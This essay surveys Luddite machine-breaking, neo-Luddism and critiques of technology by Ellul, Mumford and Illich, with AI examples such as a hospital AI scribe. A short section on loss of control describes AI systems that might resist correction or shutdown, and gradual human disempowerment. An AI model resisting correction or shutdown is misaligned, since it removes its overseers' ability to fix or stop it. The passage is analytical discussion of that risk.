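# Neo-Luddite and anti-industrial critiques of technological civilization

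## From machine-breaking to neo-Luddism

Neo-Luddism is opposition to many or all modern technologies because of what they do to people, communities and nature. Activists and writers have called themselves neo-Luddites since about 1990. The movement draws on an older body of writing, the anti-industrial critique, whose proponents argue that industrial technology as a whole causes the harm, so better owners or more careful users would not cure it. Much of this writing dates from after 1950. Most of its readers went no further than giving up a television or moving to a farm, but a very small number turned to violence.

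Neo-Luddism takes its name from the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and about 1817. Their aims were much narrower than those of most neo-Luddites.

### The Luddites

Luddism began in the hosiery trade of Nottinghamshire, where knitters made stockings on hand-worked frames that many of them rented from the hosiers who bought their work. The trade had used these frames for two centuries. Carl Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* lists the knitters' actual grievances: low piece rates, the hiring of people who had served no apprenticeship, payment in goods instead of cash, and wider frames for making "cut-ups", cheap stockings stitched together from pieces. In February 1811 knitters at the village of Arnold broke into workshops, pulled the jack-wires out of the frames and left them in local churches to press their employers for better terms.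 After the employers refused, a crowd at Arnold destroyed about 60 frames on the night of 11 March.

The Luddites often chose their targets carefully. When a group attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell in November 1811, one of them was shot dead on the way in, and the rest wrecked every wide frame but left the standard frames alone. Robert Baker, a Nottingham magistrate, described the same pattern in a February 1812 letter to the Home Office, which appears in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*. He wrote that the frame-breakers targeted wide frames and hosiers who paid below the going rate, and seldom touched other property. In one case they stole some cloth and returned it the next day. But Baker also acknowledged that some attacks had no traceable motive. One may have been the January 1812 raid at Lenton, where masked men destroyed five frames even though their operators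 certified, on the reward poster, that they had been earning the full price.

Further north, in Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth with hand shears, attacked the shearing frames that mechanized their work. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked power looms. In April 1812, armed defenders beat off an attack on William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds in Yorkshire, killing two Luddites. The croppers then resolved to murder the owners of the large mills, and they assassinated one, William Horsfall.

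Parliament responded by raising the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death, and the government sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to the Peninsula in 1808. A special court at York hanged 17 men in January 1813 and transported others to the colonies, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. (Ludd, the movement's imaginary "general", was named after a man said to have destroyed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779.) Organized machine-breaking in the cloth trades ended soon after the hangings, though scattered attacks went on for several years.

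### Bargaining by riot

Eric Hobsbawm (1952) argued in *The machine breakers* that much of the wrecking was "collective bargaining by riot" and had little to do with the machines themselves. A strike fails if some people keep working, and knitters worked alone or in small groups scattered over many villages, with no strike fund. Smashing a knitting frame was certain to stop work on it, since strike-breakers could not use it either, and the hosier who owned it bore the loss. The town clerk of Nottingham similarly reported in 1814 that knitters could simply withdraw their labour from a firm whose men owned their own frames, but that against firms that rented frames out, destroying them was perhaps the most effective method.

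Hobsbawm accepted that other workers attacked labour-saving machines as such, but added that even they were selective about which ones. Lancashire rioters in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies of 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which only a factory could use.

Hobsbawm pushed the argument too far in places. His claim that the East Midlands movement was not directed against new machinery at all is hard to reconcile with Bulwell or with Baker's letter. He also thought that wrecking belonged to trades where unions hardly existed, but Griffin points out that the Wiltshire cloth workers who burned mills in 1802 had a short-lived proto-union. Hobsbawm's main idea, that the breakers sought wages, standing and control of their trade, survives these objections. He granted that wrecking could not stop industrial capitalism, but thought it had delayed the introduction of machines in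 particular districts, sometimes by years.

The best numerical evidence comes from the later Swing riots of 1830–32, when farm workers across England burned ricks and attacked threshing machines. Threshing, the beating of grain from its husks, had supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold. In *Rage against the Machines*, the economists Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate machines, then matched them with riot records for 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one.

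That gap could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided machines where they feared trouble, or some third factor may have driven both machine use and unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to test whether the machines caused riots. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and British farmers sowed less of it on heavy clay, so parishes with heavy clay were less likely to have a thresher. Clay had no visible connection with unrest before 1830. Parishes on lighter soils had both more threshers and more riots, as one would expect if the machines caused the riots.

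The evidence that threshing machines led to more riots is convincing, but the estimated size of the effect is much less so. The soil method gives more than six extra riots for each recorded machine, compared with about 0.4 in a plain regression. Of the 320 parishes where rioters are known to have attacked threshing machines, only 36 had an advertisement mentioning one. Each recorded machine therefore probably represents several that did not appear in the newspapers, which would inflate the larger estimate.

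The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where displaced labourers could look for other work, as in remote ones. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive, because the soil method loses statistical power in the smaller samples. The comparisons do fit Hobsbawm's view that people resisted machines most when the machines took their last source of income.

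### How the name came back

For most of the next two centuries, "Luddite" was an insult. Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, tried to reclaim the word with *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990), which appeared in the American magazine *Utne Reader*.

Glendinning writes that neo-Luddites oppose technologies that are destructive at root, not technology itself, which she calls intrinsic to human creativity. She argues that no technology is neutral, because each reflects the interests of those who designed it, and that "is this useful to me?" is the wrong test, because it ignores harm to everyone else. She wants to eliminate six kinds of technology: nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, television, electromagnetic and computer technologies. She would replace them with community-scale solar, wind and water power, organic methods in farming and medicine, and tools that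 their users design and can understand.

The programme is hard to take literally. Without chemical and electromagnetic technologies, nobody could make a solar panel or the generator in a wind turbine. Glendinning does not explain who would do the dismantling, or in what order, and she gives no evidence for the claim that electromagnetic radiation causes disease. Glendinning (2012) later recalled that bold language was much more common in that period, and the list may be best read as an example of it.

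In *Rebels Against the Future* (1995), the American writer Kirkpatrick Sale retells the Luddite rising and then applies it to computers and the global economy. He argues that the workers objected to the machinery and, more broadly, to an economy of unrestrained competition that dissolved older communities, and that the same economy is now wrecking the natural world. Sale bet an editor of Wired that industrial society would collapse by 2020. When newspapers printed the essay of the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people, Sale judged it badly written and badly argued. But he admitted that the two of them shared "a great many views", as Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back* recounts.

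Kaczynski's arrest came a few days before the Second Luddite Congress, which met in a Quaker meetinghouse in Barnesville, Ohio, in April 1996. Despite the name, there had been no earlier congress. Lionel Basney, in *Questioning Progress*, describes 250 delegates, among them farmers, lawyers and at least one engineer, with children playing around the sessions. Sale gave the keynote. The delegates called for a "Revolution of Hearts" through local communities, not an uprising. Basney contrasts Kaczynski with the original Luddites, whom he describes as open, communal and careful to distinguish between machine and person. They were communal, but they wore masks and swore oaths of secrecy, a proclamation in Ned Ludd's name threatened informers with death, and Luddites killed the mill owner William Horsfall.

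### Four positions

By 1996, "Luddite" covered framework knitters, Quakers and people who thought that industrial society had to end. It still does, which causes much confusion. For example, if a translation agency moved its staff from translating to correcting AI output, at lower pay, four critics who might all accept the label would object to different things.

When a translation agency adopts machine translation, the labour Luddite asks who owns the system and who loses by it. Most of this objection would disappear if the translators could bargain over how the agency uses the system and share in the savings. The selective refuser declines to use it, alone or with a community, but may be content for others to continue. The reformer wants a different tool that translators can understand and alter, and that does not tie them to a distant company. The abolitionist considers all these responses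 inadequate because the system needs data centres, power grids and mines, and wants that whole apparatus dismantled.

The knitters of Nottinghamshire were mostly labour Luddites. The refusers include the Amish and the farmer and essayist Wendell Berry, who said he was less against technology than for community. The historian Theodore Roszak was a mild refuser. He wrote in *In Defense of the Living Earth* that he loved films and electricity and had typed his essay on a word processor, but still considered himself a neo-Luddite. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended refusal from households to all of humanity in 2000, when he proposed that people give up certain lines of research. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex systems, would have abandoned nuclear power but kept most other technologies.

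The reformers include the historian Lewis Mumford, the social critic Ivan Illich and the political theorist Langdon Winner, who all asked which kinds of technology leave people in charge of their own lives. Glendinning belongs with them by her own account, though her list of six goes well beyond reform. The abolitionists include Kaczynski; John Zerzan, an anarchist who traces domination to agriculture and earlier; and Derrick Jensen, who wants activists to bring down industrial civilization. Sale shares the abolitionists' diagnosis, but he favors small communities, as the reformers do, and rejects violence.

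Other critics do not fit the neo-Luddite label. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul described technique, meaning the most efficient methods in every field, as a system that directs itself, but he offered no plan for dismantling it. Paul Virilio, also French, wrote about the accidents that each invention brings with it and offered no programme either. Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens, who coined "collapsology" for the study of collapse, expect industrial civilization to break down whether or not anyone tries to bring it down. Paul Kingsnorth of the Dark Mountain Project and Jem Bendell, who coined "deep adaptation", ask how to live with that prospect.

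The revival around AI has mostly been about labour, and its best-known voice is the journalist Brian Merchant, author of a history of the Luddites called *Blood in the Machine*. In Straight White American Jesus' *The Luddites and the Fight Against Big Tech* (2025), a podcast interview, Merchant compared the use of AI to displace workers and worsen jobs with what the weavers faced. That September, he announced in his newsletter that a "Luddite renaissance" was in full swing. In *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he argues that the wide frame made worse stockings, which fell apart at the seam, but let hosiers use cheaper labour. Similarly, AI needs to be only good enough for managers to reclassify skilled work as checking, and the threat of it can discourage employees from asking for a raise. Merchant draws on the stories of hundreds of workers who answered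 his appeal. He concedes that this makes the sample somewhat self-selecting, so it can show how the pressure works but not how common it is.

Some people refuse only selected technologies. On 27 September 2025 a mostly young crowd marched on the Tesla and Apple stores in Manhattan. One of the marchers, Logan Lane, said that the Luddite Club, whose members give up smartphones, had chapters in about 25 places, according to the blog post *Luddite protest in New York* (2025). Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, thinks that under real economic pressure only someone with an extreme ideological commitment would practise "AI abstinence". Williams, an astrophysicist, finds a closer parallel in enclosure. The complaint is again about ownership, namely that AI companies are turning humanity's shared writing into private wealth.

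### Loss of control of AI

Merchant's complaint rests on the assumption that management controls AI. A different fear is that nobody will control it. The broad term "AI risk" covers serious harm from AI systems, including crime, accidents, mass unemployment and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct faults in AI systems or the institutions that run on them, shut them down, or decide what they are for.

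People could lose control suddenly, if capable AI systems successfully resisted correction or shutdown. They could also lose it gradually, as firms, armies and governments hand more and more tasks to AI until human decisions have little effect. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, and it could happen without any AI system rebelling. An official may still have a working off switch but be unable to use it, because doing so would also stop pensions, hospitals and the power supply.

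## Technique as a self-directing system: Jacques Ellul

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), who taught history and sociology at Bordeaux, made the best-known argument for autonomous technology, the claim that technology develops by its own logic and that people adapt to it more than they direct it. He thought people had stopped directing it by the middle of the twentieth century. His book *La Technique* presented the argument in 1954 but attracted little attention in France. The novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it to an American research centre, and the English translation came out in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. It is now Ellul's best-known book, according to *Confronting the Technological Society* (The New Atlantis, 2014).

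### What Ellul means by technique

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) defines technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field, for a given stage of development. By "absolute" he means that specialists now calculate which available method is best, instead of settling for one that is better than another.

For Ellul, technique begins when people deliberately compare methods, measure the results and keep the most efficient one. Someone who climbs a tree to pick fruit has a method, as does a smith who forges a sword the way his father did, but neither is using technique in this sense. When others see the gain in efficiency, they do the same in fields that used to run on habit or instinct. Ellul finds technique in shaving, swimming, the Normandy landings and the Nazi crematoria.

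Machines are only a small part of what Ellul means by technique. He also includes economic plans, which are purely intellectual, as well as propaganda, office organization, teaching methods and surgery. He calls the machine "pure technique", the model that the other methods approach, but he thought technique had come to grow fastest in the organization of people.

Technique is also more than applied science. Inventors developed the steam engine by trial and error, and the scientific explanation came two centuries later. Michael Faraday could not work out precise theories of matter because nobody could yet produce a good enough vacuum. The sociologists Pinch and Bijker later gave Ellul some support in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), where they described attempts to measure how far technology depends on science as rather frustrating.

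Ellul also separates technique from capitalism, though he acknowledges their historical connection. *Technique and Control* (Elwell, 2026) lists the conditions that Ellul thought had let technique spread so quickly from the late eighteenth century: a long accumulation of know-how, a growing population, an economy both stable and flexible, and the weakening of the churches, guilds and villages that had resisted novelty. Factory owners promoted technique because it was profitable. But Soviet planners wanted the same methods, and capitalists sometimes held technique back by buying patents to keep new machines out of use. Ellul would therefore expect little from the labour Luddite's remedy, because translators who owned their agency's software would still feel obliged to run it in the most efficient way.

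### The characteristics of technique

Ellul's idea of self-directing technique is usable if it means that people in many offices, laboratories and workshops keep applying the same test, and that their choices add up to a direction none of them picked. He often writes as if technique had wishes of its own, which makes no sense if taken literally.

He calls the first characteristic the automatism of technical choice. Once calculation has shown that one method gives the best result, nobody really chooses it, just as nobody chooses whether four is greater than three. He gives the example of surgeons, who perform a previously impossible operation once they become able to. Automatism also works against nontechnical activities. In Ellul's account, politics depended on personal flair until Lenin turned it into a method that even a mediocre politician could apply with decent results. Opponents then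 had to develop their own method or use far more resources for the same effect.

Self-augmentation means that technique grows out of its own earlier results. One of Ellul's examples is the kitchen waste-disposal unit. It saves housework but sends food scraps into rivers, where the bacteria that break them down need large amounts of oxygen, so engineers must find a way to replace it. Discoveries also seem to come when the groundwork is ready, no matter who is working on them. In 1939, researchers in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had all reached almost the same point in atomic physics.

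Under Ellul's two laws of self-augmentation, technical progress within a given civilization is irreversible, and it tends to advance geometrically because every new method can combine with the existing ones. The second law is too strong. Ten methods give 45 possible pairs and twenty give 190, so the number of pairs grows fast but not geometrically, and most of the pairs are useless. Ellul also reports that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for 150 years. That is about a 33,000-fold increase, and the doubling could not continue for many more decades because there would not be enough people.

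Ellul uses "monism" to mean that all techniques form one whole, so nobody can sort them into good and bad or blame the bad ones on misuse. His example is the French police. By 1951 they had a punched-card index that could search crimes by hour, weapon or stolen object, and files on everyone they had ever suspected, even where there were no legal proceedings. Ellul thinks the suspect files follow from the job of policing, though a civil libertarian would call them an abuse. He reasons that police who want to be sure of catching every criminal need to know what every citizen is doing.

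The universalism of technique is both geographical and qualitative. When France built an oil port at Lavéra, near Marseille, the tankers determined the channel depth, dock type and storage tanks. Without such a port, each ton of crude cost about three dollars more to land, so harbours everywhere grew alike. Ellul argues in *The Technological System* (1980) that politics makes no difference to this. He recounts that when Peru asked Soviet experts in 1968 how to mine the copper at Cuajone, they advised it to hire the Americans. The qualitative side is the spread of technique into every part of life, including art, family and leisure.

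Autonomy, the last characteristic on the list, means that law, morality and politics no longer limit technique, although physics and biology still do. Ellul takes his most telling example from the historian Siegfried Giedion. Mechanized bakeries did badly at first because dough, a living substance, did not suit the machines. The manufacturers had set out to make the bread people liked. They tried to change the bread, and machine-made bread eventually succeeded because they had changed people's taste.

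In *The Technological System*, the later book, Ellul adds that the system lacks feedback. A thermostat has feedback because it measures the gap between the actual temperature and the desired one and adjusts the furnace. Ellul argues that the technological system has nothing comparable that acts on the source of a harm, and that people compensate for the effects instead. He describes how social services spring up for those whom technical change has left behind, and how television and travel make up for dull work. Such repairs make life more pleasant, but they also relieve the discomfort that might have led people to change the cause. This idea is more precise than most of the 1954 list, because one can check whether complaints in any institution ever reach somebody with the power to stop what is causing them.

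### The argument and its premises

Ellul never lays out his case as a formal argument, but it comes to something like this:

1. In every field, at any given time, one method is the most efficient.
2. People can neither justify refusing that method nor keep up the refusal.
3. Each new method creates problems that only further methods can solve.
4. Methods depend on one another so closely that nobody can keep the good effects and drop the bad.
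5. So nobody steers the whole.

Methods can be ranked by efficiency as simply as the numbers three and four only if they are measured on a single scale. If one method is faster and another is safer, someone must first decide how much safety to give up for speed. Ellul's own example shows this. He says that industrial firms concentrated their plants and later began to break them up again because the concentrated plant was less efficient "from another point of view," which someone had to adopt.

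The early bicycle is the standard case against Ellul. The high-wheeled "Ordinary" of the 1870s was fast and easy to fall off. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* identifies several groups who saw it differently, including producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who objected to cycling altogether. The young men were mostly well off and rode for sport, so they wanted speed. Women wanted stability, and many people thought it improper for them to ride a high-wheeler, according to the teaching notes *The Social Construction*. The low-wheeled "safety" bicycle, with its chain drive, diamond frame and air tyres, took nineteen years to become the accepted form. Rosen reports in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* that Pinch and Bijker considered women, elderly men and racing cyclists the crucial groups.

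Pinch and Bijker took their approach from the sociology of science, where researchers had begun to explain accepted and rejected theories by the same kinds of social cause. By this approach, "it worked better" cannot explain why the safety bicycle won, because the groups disagreed about what a bicycle was for. Nobody could call one design the most efficient until the groups had settled that question.

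The philosopher Andrew Feenberg turns this into a general claim. Technical requirements rule out designs that fail, but they usually leave several that work, and the choice among those depends on social interests. Later engineers inherit the chosen design and see it as simply the efficient one. Boilers on American steamboats, for example, exploded for decades while owners resisted the cost of safer ones. Congress imposed safety rules in 1852, and safety gradually became part of what engineers meant by a good boiler.

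Pinch, Bijker and Feenberg refute the premise as Ellul states it, but part of it survives. Everyone who argued over the bicycle wanted a better machine. Supporters of the air tyre presented it as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until it began to win races. After that, a racer who preferred solid tyres lost. Automatism looks real wherever people agree on how to measure a technology's success. The bicycle case is also less useful for understanding people with no influence over a design, and *The Social Construction of Technology* draws on organizational sociology and political economy to bring in the larger structures that shape a technology.

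Ellul thinks refusing technique fails for two reasons. The first is moral pressure. When a union leader said that productivity was a scourge during a recession, people reacted as if he had said something antisocial. The second is that a person or country that refuses technique will lose to one that does not. This second reason depends on competition, which later writers worked out more fully, and it has little force where there is no rival.

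Ellul's own evidence also includes lasting refusals of technology. In 1933, he reports, capitalists acquired the machines of England's largest glass factory and destroyed them. He treated such behaviour as a fatal weakness and predicted that automatism would crush capitalism, but it was the Soviet Union that collapsed. By 1980 he was criticizing the French politician Michel Rocard for believing that capitalism hindered the use of discoveries, and asking why, in that case, it worked rather well in Japan and West Germany. He was right to change his mind, but he did not admit that he had, and wrote in his late book *The Technological Bluff* that he had "no need to correct or modify anything" in his earlier analysis.

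The waste-disposal unit is a fair example of a solution that creates new problems, and others are easy to find. The important question is whether the new problems are bigger or smaller than the old ones. If each solution leaves a problem half as bad as the one it removed, a sixteenth of the original trouble remains after four rounds, whereas if each new problem is one and a half times as bad, the trouble grows about fivefold. Ellul asserts that the new effects are "no less disastrous" than the old ones, but in the preface to the same book he declines to draw up a balance sheet because, he says, nobody could accurately account for technique's total effects. If he is right about that, he cannot know that the problems don't shrink.

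Ellul predicted that the world could produce enough food for five billion people only through forced labour and "a new kind of slavery". World population passed five billion in 1987 and eight billion in 2022. Hunger has persisted, but most people eat without such a system of forced labour.

Ellul's claim that good and bad effects are inseparable is hardest to defend for nuclear power, his boldest example. He says that anyone who encourages atomic research must go through the stage of the bomb before reaching the power station. Canada and Japan have both run nuclear power stations without building a bomb. Ellul could fairly answer that they used knowledge from other countries' weapons programmes, so the world as a whole did go through that stage, but this does not show that each country must do so.

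The insecticide DDT is a more mixed case. Ellul noted in the 1950s that its makers had declared it harmless to warm-blooded animals before researchers found it poisonous in fatty solution, as in the milk of treated cows. Governments later banned it on farms, while many still allowed it against malarial mosquitoes, so they did separate one use from another. But farmers mostly switched to other insecticides, which fits Ellul's claim that whoever rejects one technique will replace it with another.

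Even if all four premises held, it would not follow that nobody steers technique. Ellul says that the state's action was "certainly the deciding factor" in atomic research, because governments at war paid for a bomb. He protects his conclusion with a rule that government intervention in technology either fails or succeeds by using political technique, which merely combines one technique with another. Under this rule, no possible event would count as steering. *The Technological System* similarly treats regional self-government, youthful nonconformity and bell-bottomed trousers as adjustments that help the system to run.

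The main weakness of the theory is that Ellul defined technique so broadly that any effective response to it is more technique. With a narrower definition, the theory can be tested, and it is true in some places and false in others. Ellul also says that politicians do sometimes decide technical questions for purely political reasons, and that the results are generally disastrous. He thereby concedes that people can steer technique, and claims that doing so causes harm. The harm does tend to grow as more people and methods come to depend on a particular technique, and this weaker version of his argument is much easier to defend than the original.

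### Ellul's reply to the charge of fatalism

Many readers concluded that Ellul thought people were helpless. In the foreword to the American edition, Ellul answered that he was describing large groups and major trends, and that his forecast was probable but could prove false. A demographer can likewise predict next year's births even though each couple decides for itself. Ellul named three things that might upset the forecast: a general war that destroyed technological society, an act of God, or a growing number of people who saw the threat to their freedom and resolved to change course. He wanted to bring about the third, and called the book "a call to the sleeper to awake".

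The main text is much less hopeful. In the final chapter Ellul writes of the coming technical world that "it is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". One can reconcile the two passages by reading the chapter as a forecast of what will happen if people do nothing. But Ellul also writes in the foreword that individual acts have no influence, "here and now", on social, political or economic mechanisms. Resistance would have to come from many people changing together, and his sociology has no account of how that happens. He advised readers to look for ways to resist in their work, their faith and their families, and he rejected violence.

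Ellul did not trust governments to control technology either. *The Technological System* reviews many writers who wanted the state to do so, and asks who would staff such a state: "Saints and martyrs?" He argued that a government competent to direct technology would have to consist largely of technicians, who would judge by the same standards as the people they were supposed to supervise. He dismissed privacy laws for government computers because the state would be enforcing them against itself. This is a serious objection to leaving everything to experts, but a weaker one to relying on courts, elections and a free press, which sometimes make governments obey rules they would prefer to ignore.

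In the later book, Ellul concedes that no technology, "however autonomous it may be", can develop outside a given economic, political and intellectual context, and that without the right conditions it will come to nothing. This helps his critics, because if he is right, people who can withhold some of those conditions can influence which technologies grow.

### A hospital considers an AI scribe

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to adopt an AI scribe, software that drafts the medical note from the audio of a consultation for the doctor to correct and sign. If the hospital runs a trial and finds that the software greatly reduces the minutes spent per note, then on Ellul's account that result settles the decision.

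But a note has several uses. It informs the next doctor, supports the bill and serves as evidence in a lawsuit, and writing it gives the doctor a moment to think through the case. By choosing to measure minutes, the board has already decided which of these matters most. It could also have counted missed symptoms, or asked whether patients talk less freely with a microphone in the room. The board could also ask for different kinds of scribe. One might delete the recording at once and draft only the routine parts, while another might keep everything and word the note to suit the billing department. This is the openness Feenberg describes, and it is greatest before the hospital signs a contract.

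A doctor who declines the scribe will see fewer patients or go home later. She may be convinced that she listens better when she takes her own notes, but she has only her impression to set against her manager's figure. The hospital faces similar pressure if a neighbouring one uses the software to attract staff. If it is the only hospital in the region and has secure public funding, it could refuse the software for years.

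Suppose the hospital adopts the scribe. Some drafts contain errors, so the hospital buys a second program to check them. Notes become longer because extra length takes no effort, and doctors ask for a third program to summarize them. The fuller notes support larger bills, and insurers respond with software of their own. Each purchase is sensible, and each addresses a problem that the previous one helped to create, much as with the waste-disposal unit and the river. Doctors also start to speak their findings aloud during examinations so that the microphone will catch them, adapting to the equipment like the people who came to prefer machine-made bread.

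For the first few months, the hospital board can cancel the contract for the AI scribe with little trouble. Then managers use the time saved to add two appointments to every clinic. After that, switching off the scribe means turning patients away, and whoever proposes it has to defend longer waiting lists. The hospital loses most of its freedom to withdraw when it enlarges the clinics, even though the software has not changed. The people who draw up the new timetable probably do not think of it as a decision about AI.

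Feedback in Ellul's sense is also missing. When doctors complain about errors, the complaints go to the supplier, who improves the program, and nobody has the job of asking whether the hospital should be recording consultations at all. The board could create that job. It could also keep the clinics at their old size for the first year, have some doctors continue writing their own notes for comparison, and give a named person the authority to end the contract if errors pass a limit fixed in advance. Ellul would call this more technique, correctly by his own definition, but it would also act on the source of the problem, which he said the system could not do. The hospital would have to go a year without the extra appointments, and if it has a long waiting list, it may well decide that it cannot wait.

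## Which technologies leave people in control: Mumford, Illich and Winner

Lewis Mumford, Ivan Illich and Langdon Winner shared much of Ellul's alarm. Ellul thought that all techniques formed one whole, so he denied that anyone could make technics democratic. The other three believed that some technologies leave people in charge while others do not, and each proposed a way to tell them apart.

AI is harder to classify than a hand loom or a hydrogen bomb. Many companies keep their AI models in data centres, and customers use them over the internet. Other developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training, so that anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a copy at home. Such an "open-weight" model seems to leave people more in control, but that depends on which people and on what they are trying to control.

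### Mumford and the megamachine

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), Mumford argued that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics is small-scale production that relies mainly on human skill and animal energy. It can include machines if the craftsman or farmer directs them. Its achievements are never very large, but it is widespread and needs little, so it recovers well from disasters. Authoritarian technics is centralized and immensely powerful, but Mumford thought it unstable.

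Authoritarian technics began in Egypt and Mesopotamia around the fourth millennium BC, when kings assembled thousands of people for work that no village could attempt. Mumford called such an organization a megamachine, and in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II)* (1970) he insisted that he meant this literally. Engineers define a machine as a set of parts arranged to perform standardized, repetitive motions, and the kings who built the pyramids used people as the parts.

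In *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)*, Mumford (1967) describes how the kings built the megamachine. Officials stored the grain in walled granaries, which gave them power over everyone who depended on it. Scribes recorded orders and deliveries so that a superior could find out who had disobeyed, and soldiers punished the offenders. But Mumford thought force would have failed without the belief that the king was a god or spoke for one.

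A machine made of people is vulnerable because the people can refuse to work. Mumford wrote that one missing link in the chain of command could stop the whole machine, and that even the Roman Empire found it wise to leave villages largely to themselves once it had collected its taxes. In Egypt in the twelfth century BC, for example, the craftsmen who cut the royal tombs near Thebes stopped work because their grain rations were late. They sat down beside the temples until officials found them some grain.

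Mumford claimed in 1964 that automation had removed this weakness, because the system no longer depended on "resistant, sometimes actively disobedient servomechanisms", by which he meant people. Two American telephone strikes show that he was only partly right. In April 1919 about 8,000 operators walked out in New England and shut down most of the region's telephone service for almost a week. In August 1983 some 675,000 telephone workers struck across the country, and callers who dialled direct hardly noticed, because automatic exchanges connected them. Repairs and installations piled up, however. Automation had taken away the operators' power to stop calls immediately, but the repairers could still have stopped them eventually. Mumford wrote as if rulers no longer needed anyone's cooperation, which was not true in 1964.

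Mumford was also inconsistent about who runs the modern megamachine. In his 1964 essay, nobody visible gives the commands, and even the managers and scientists are trapped in the organization they have built. By 1970 he was insisting that a realistic account of wartime America had to include the roles of the President, whom he cast as the king, and of a secret priesthood of scientists. The later version is more useful because voters and courts can hold a president to account.

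Modern governments seldom use violence to make people work, so Mumford explained people's obedience as the result of a "magnificent bribe". People can have food, housing, fast transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that even the rich once lacked. In return, they must ask for nothing that the system does not provide and take everything it does, in the amounts that suit its managers. Mumford wrote that once someone accepts, "no further choice remains".

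The first half of this is convincing and explains why so few people revolt against arrangements they complain about, but the second half is too strong. The teenagers of the Luddite Club gave up smartphones and kept electricity, antibiotics and the subway, and nobody made them take the whole package. Still, accepting one item often commits people to others. Someone who takes a job across town may need a car, and then a loan and insurance. Mumford noticed this pattern but did not explain how it arises.

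Mumford proposed to cut modern technology back, rather than abolish it, until people could step in, choose alternatives and use it for their own purposes. He wanted cities to suit walkers, for example, and mothers to have more say in childbirth. His favourite example was the astronaut John Glenn, who had to take over by hand when his capsule's automatic controls failed.

By this standard, the home copy of an AI model is democratic while someone is using it. The user decides what it is for, and it keeps working if the developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt. But the developer trained it in a data centre, on chips that only a handful of factories can make, and few technologies have a more centralized origin. Mumford let his craftsmen use machines and did not ask where the machines came from. Under his rule, using the model is therefore democratic but making it is undemocratic, and he offers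 no way to combine the two judgments.

### Illich's convivial tools

Illich, a former priest who ran a study centre in Cuernavaca, Mexico, had read Mumford and agreed with him about the ancient kings. In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich (1973) observed that before engines, a ruler could command only the energy his subjects gave up, willingly or not. But Illich was more interested in what ordinary people could still do for themselves.

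Illich called a tool convivial if anyone can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they have chosen. One person's use must not prevent another's. Nobody should need a certificate to use it, and its existence should not oblige anyone to use it. By "tool" he meant any deliberately designed device, including schools and marriage laws as well as drills and brooms.

Illich counted the telephone as convivial because anyone with a coin can ring anyone else and say whatever they please, so a tool need not be simple to qualify. A network of multilane highways does not qualify, even if a workers' commune owns it. Illich therefore rejected the labour Luddite's question about ownership, or at least put it second. The commentary *Tools for Conviviality Argument Insight Influence* (2022) stresses that users cannot make just any tool convivial by meaning well. Illich's own example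 was a kindly teacher in a compulsory school, whose pupils still learn which class they belong to.

Illich warned against applying these tests mechanically. A convivial society could keep some intercity trains, ocean-going ships and power stations, and even television, if they did not crowd out everything else. He left each community to decide the right balance. This is sensible, but it means his criteria almost never settle an argument about a particular machine.

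Illich was more definite about when institutions go wrong, and argued that they pass two thresholds. In his account, medicine passed the first in about 1913, when a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of effective treatment from a medical graduate. Clean water, soap, aspirin and quinine did a great deal of measurable good. Medicine passed the second in the mid-1950s, when more treatment began to cause more suffering than it relieved. Illich pointed to drug-resistant microbes, months of extra life on a machine, and families who had lost the ability to care for their own sick.

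The second date looks less plausible now. American life expectancy was just under 70 in 1955 and is now about 79, and medicine deserves at least part of the credit. Illich guarded against this kind of objection by saying that his argument did not depend on the exact years, and that society has no way to measure loneliness, illusion and prolonged suffering. But without a way to measure the harm, nobody can tell when an institution has passed the threshold. The idea works better for single treatments. An antibiotic that cures pneumonia does nothing for a cold, and using it for one helps breed resistant bacteria.

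Illich offered China's "barefoot doctors" as proof that a society could turn back. These were farm workers who took short courses and then treated their neighbours. He wondered whether the scheme would last. It largely collapsed in the early 1980s, after the government broke up the communes that had paid for it.

Radical monopoly is a stronger idea. If one company sold all the soft drinks in Nicaragua, it would have an ordinary monopoly, but thirsty people could still drink water. A monopoly becomes radical when one type of product crowds out the ways people used to meet a need for themselves, however many firms sell it. Walking is hardly an option in Los Angeles, for example, even though drivers can choose among dozens of makes of car.

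Illich (1973), in *Energy and Equity*, describes how this happens in two stages. First, planners rearrange a place to benefit people with fast vehicles. New roads cut between neighbours, clinics move out of walking distance, and doctors stop visiting homes. Then everyone else has to buy at least some motor transport to reach what used to be nearby. Mumford's idea of the bribe didn't explain why people take the whole package. In Illich's account, they take it without being ordered to because the alternatives to each part gradually disappear.

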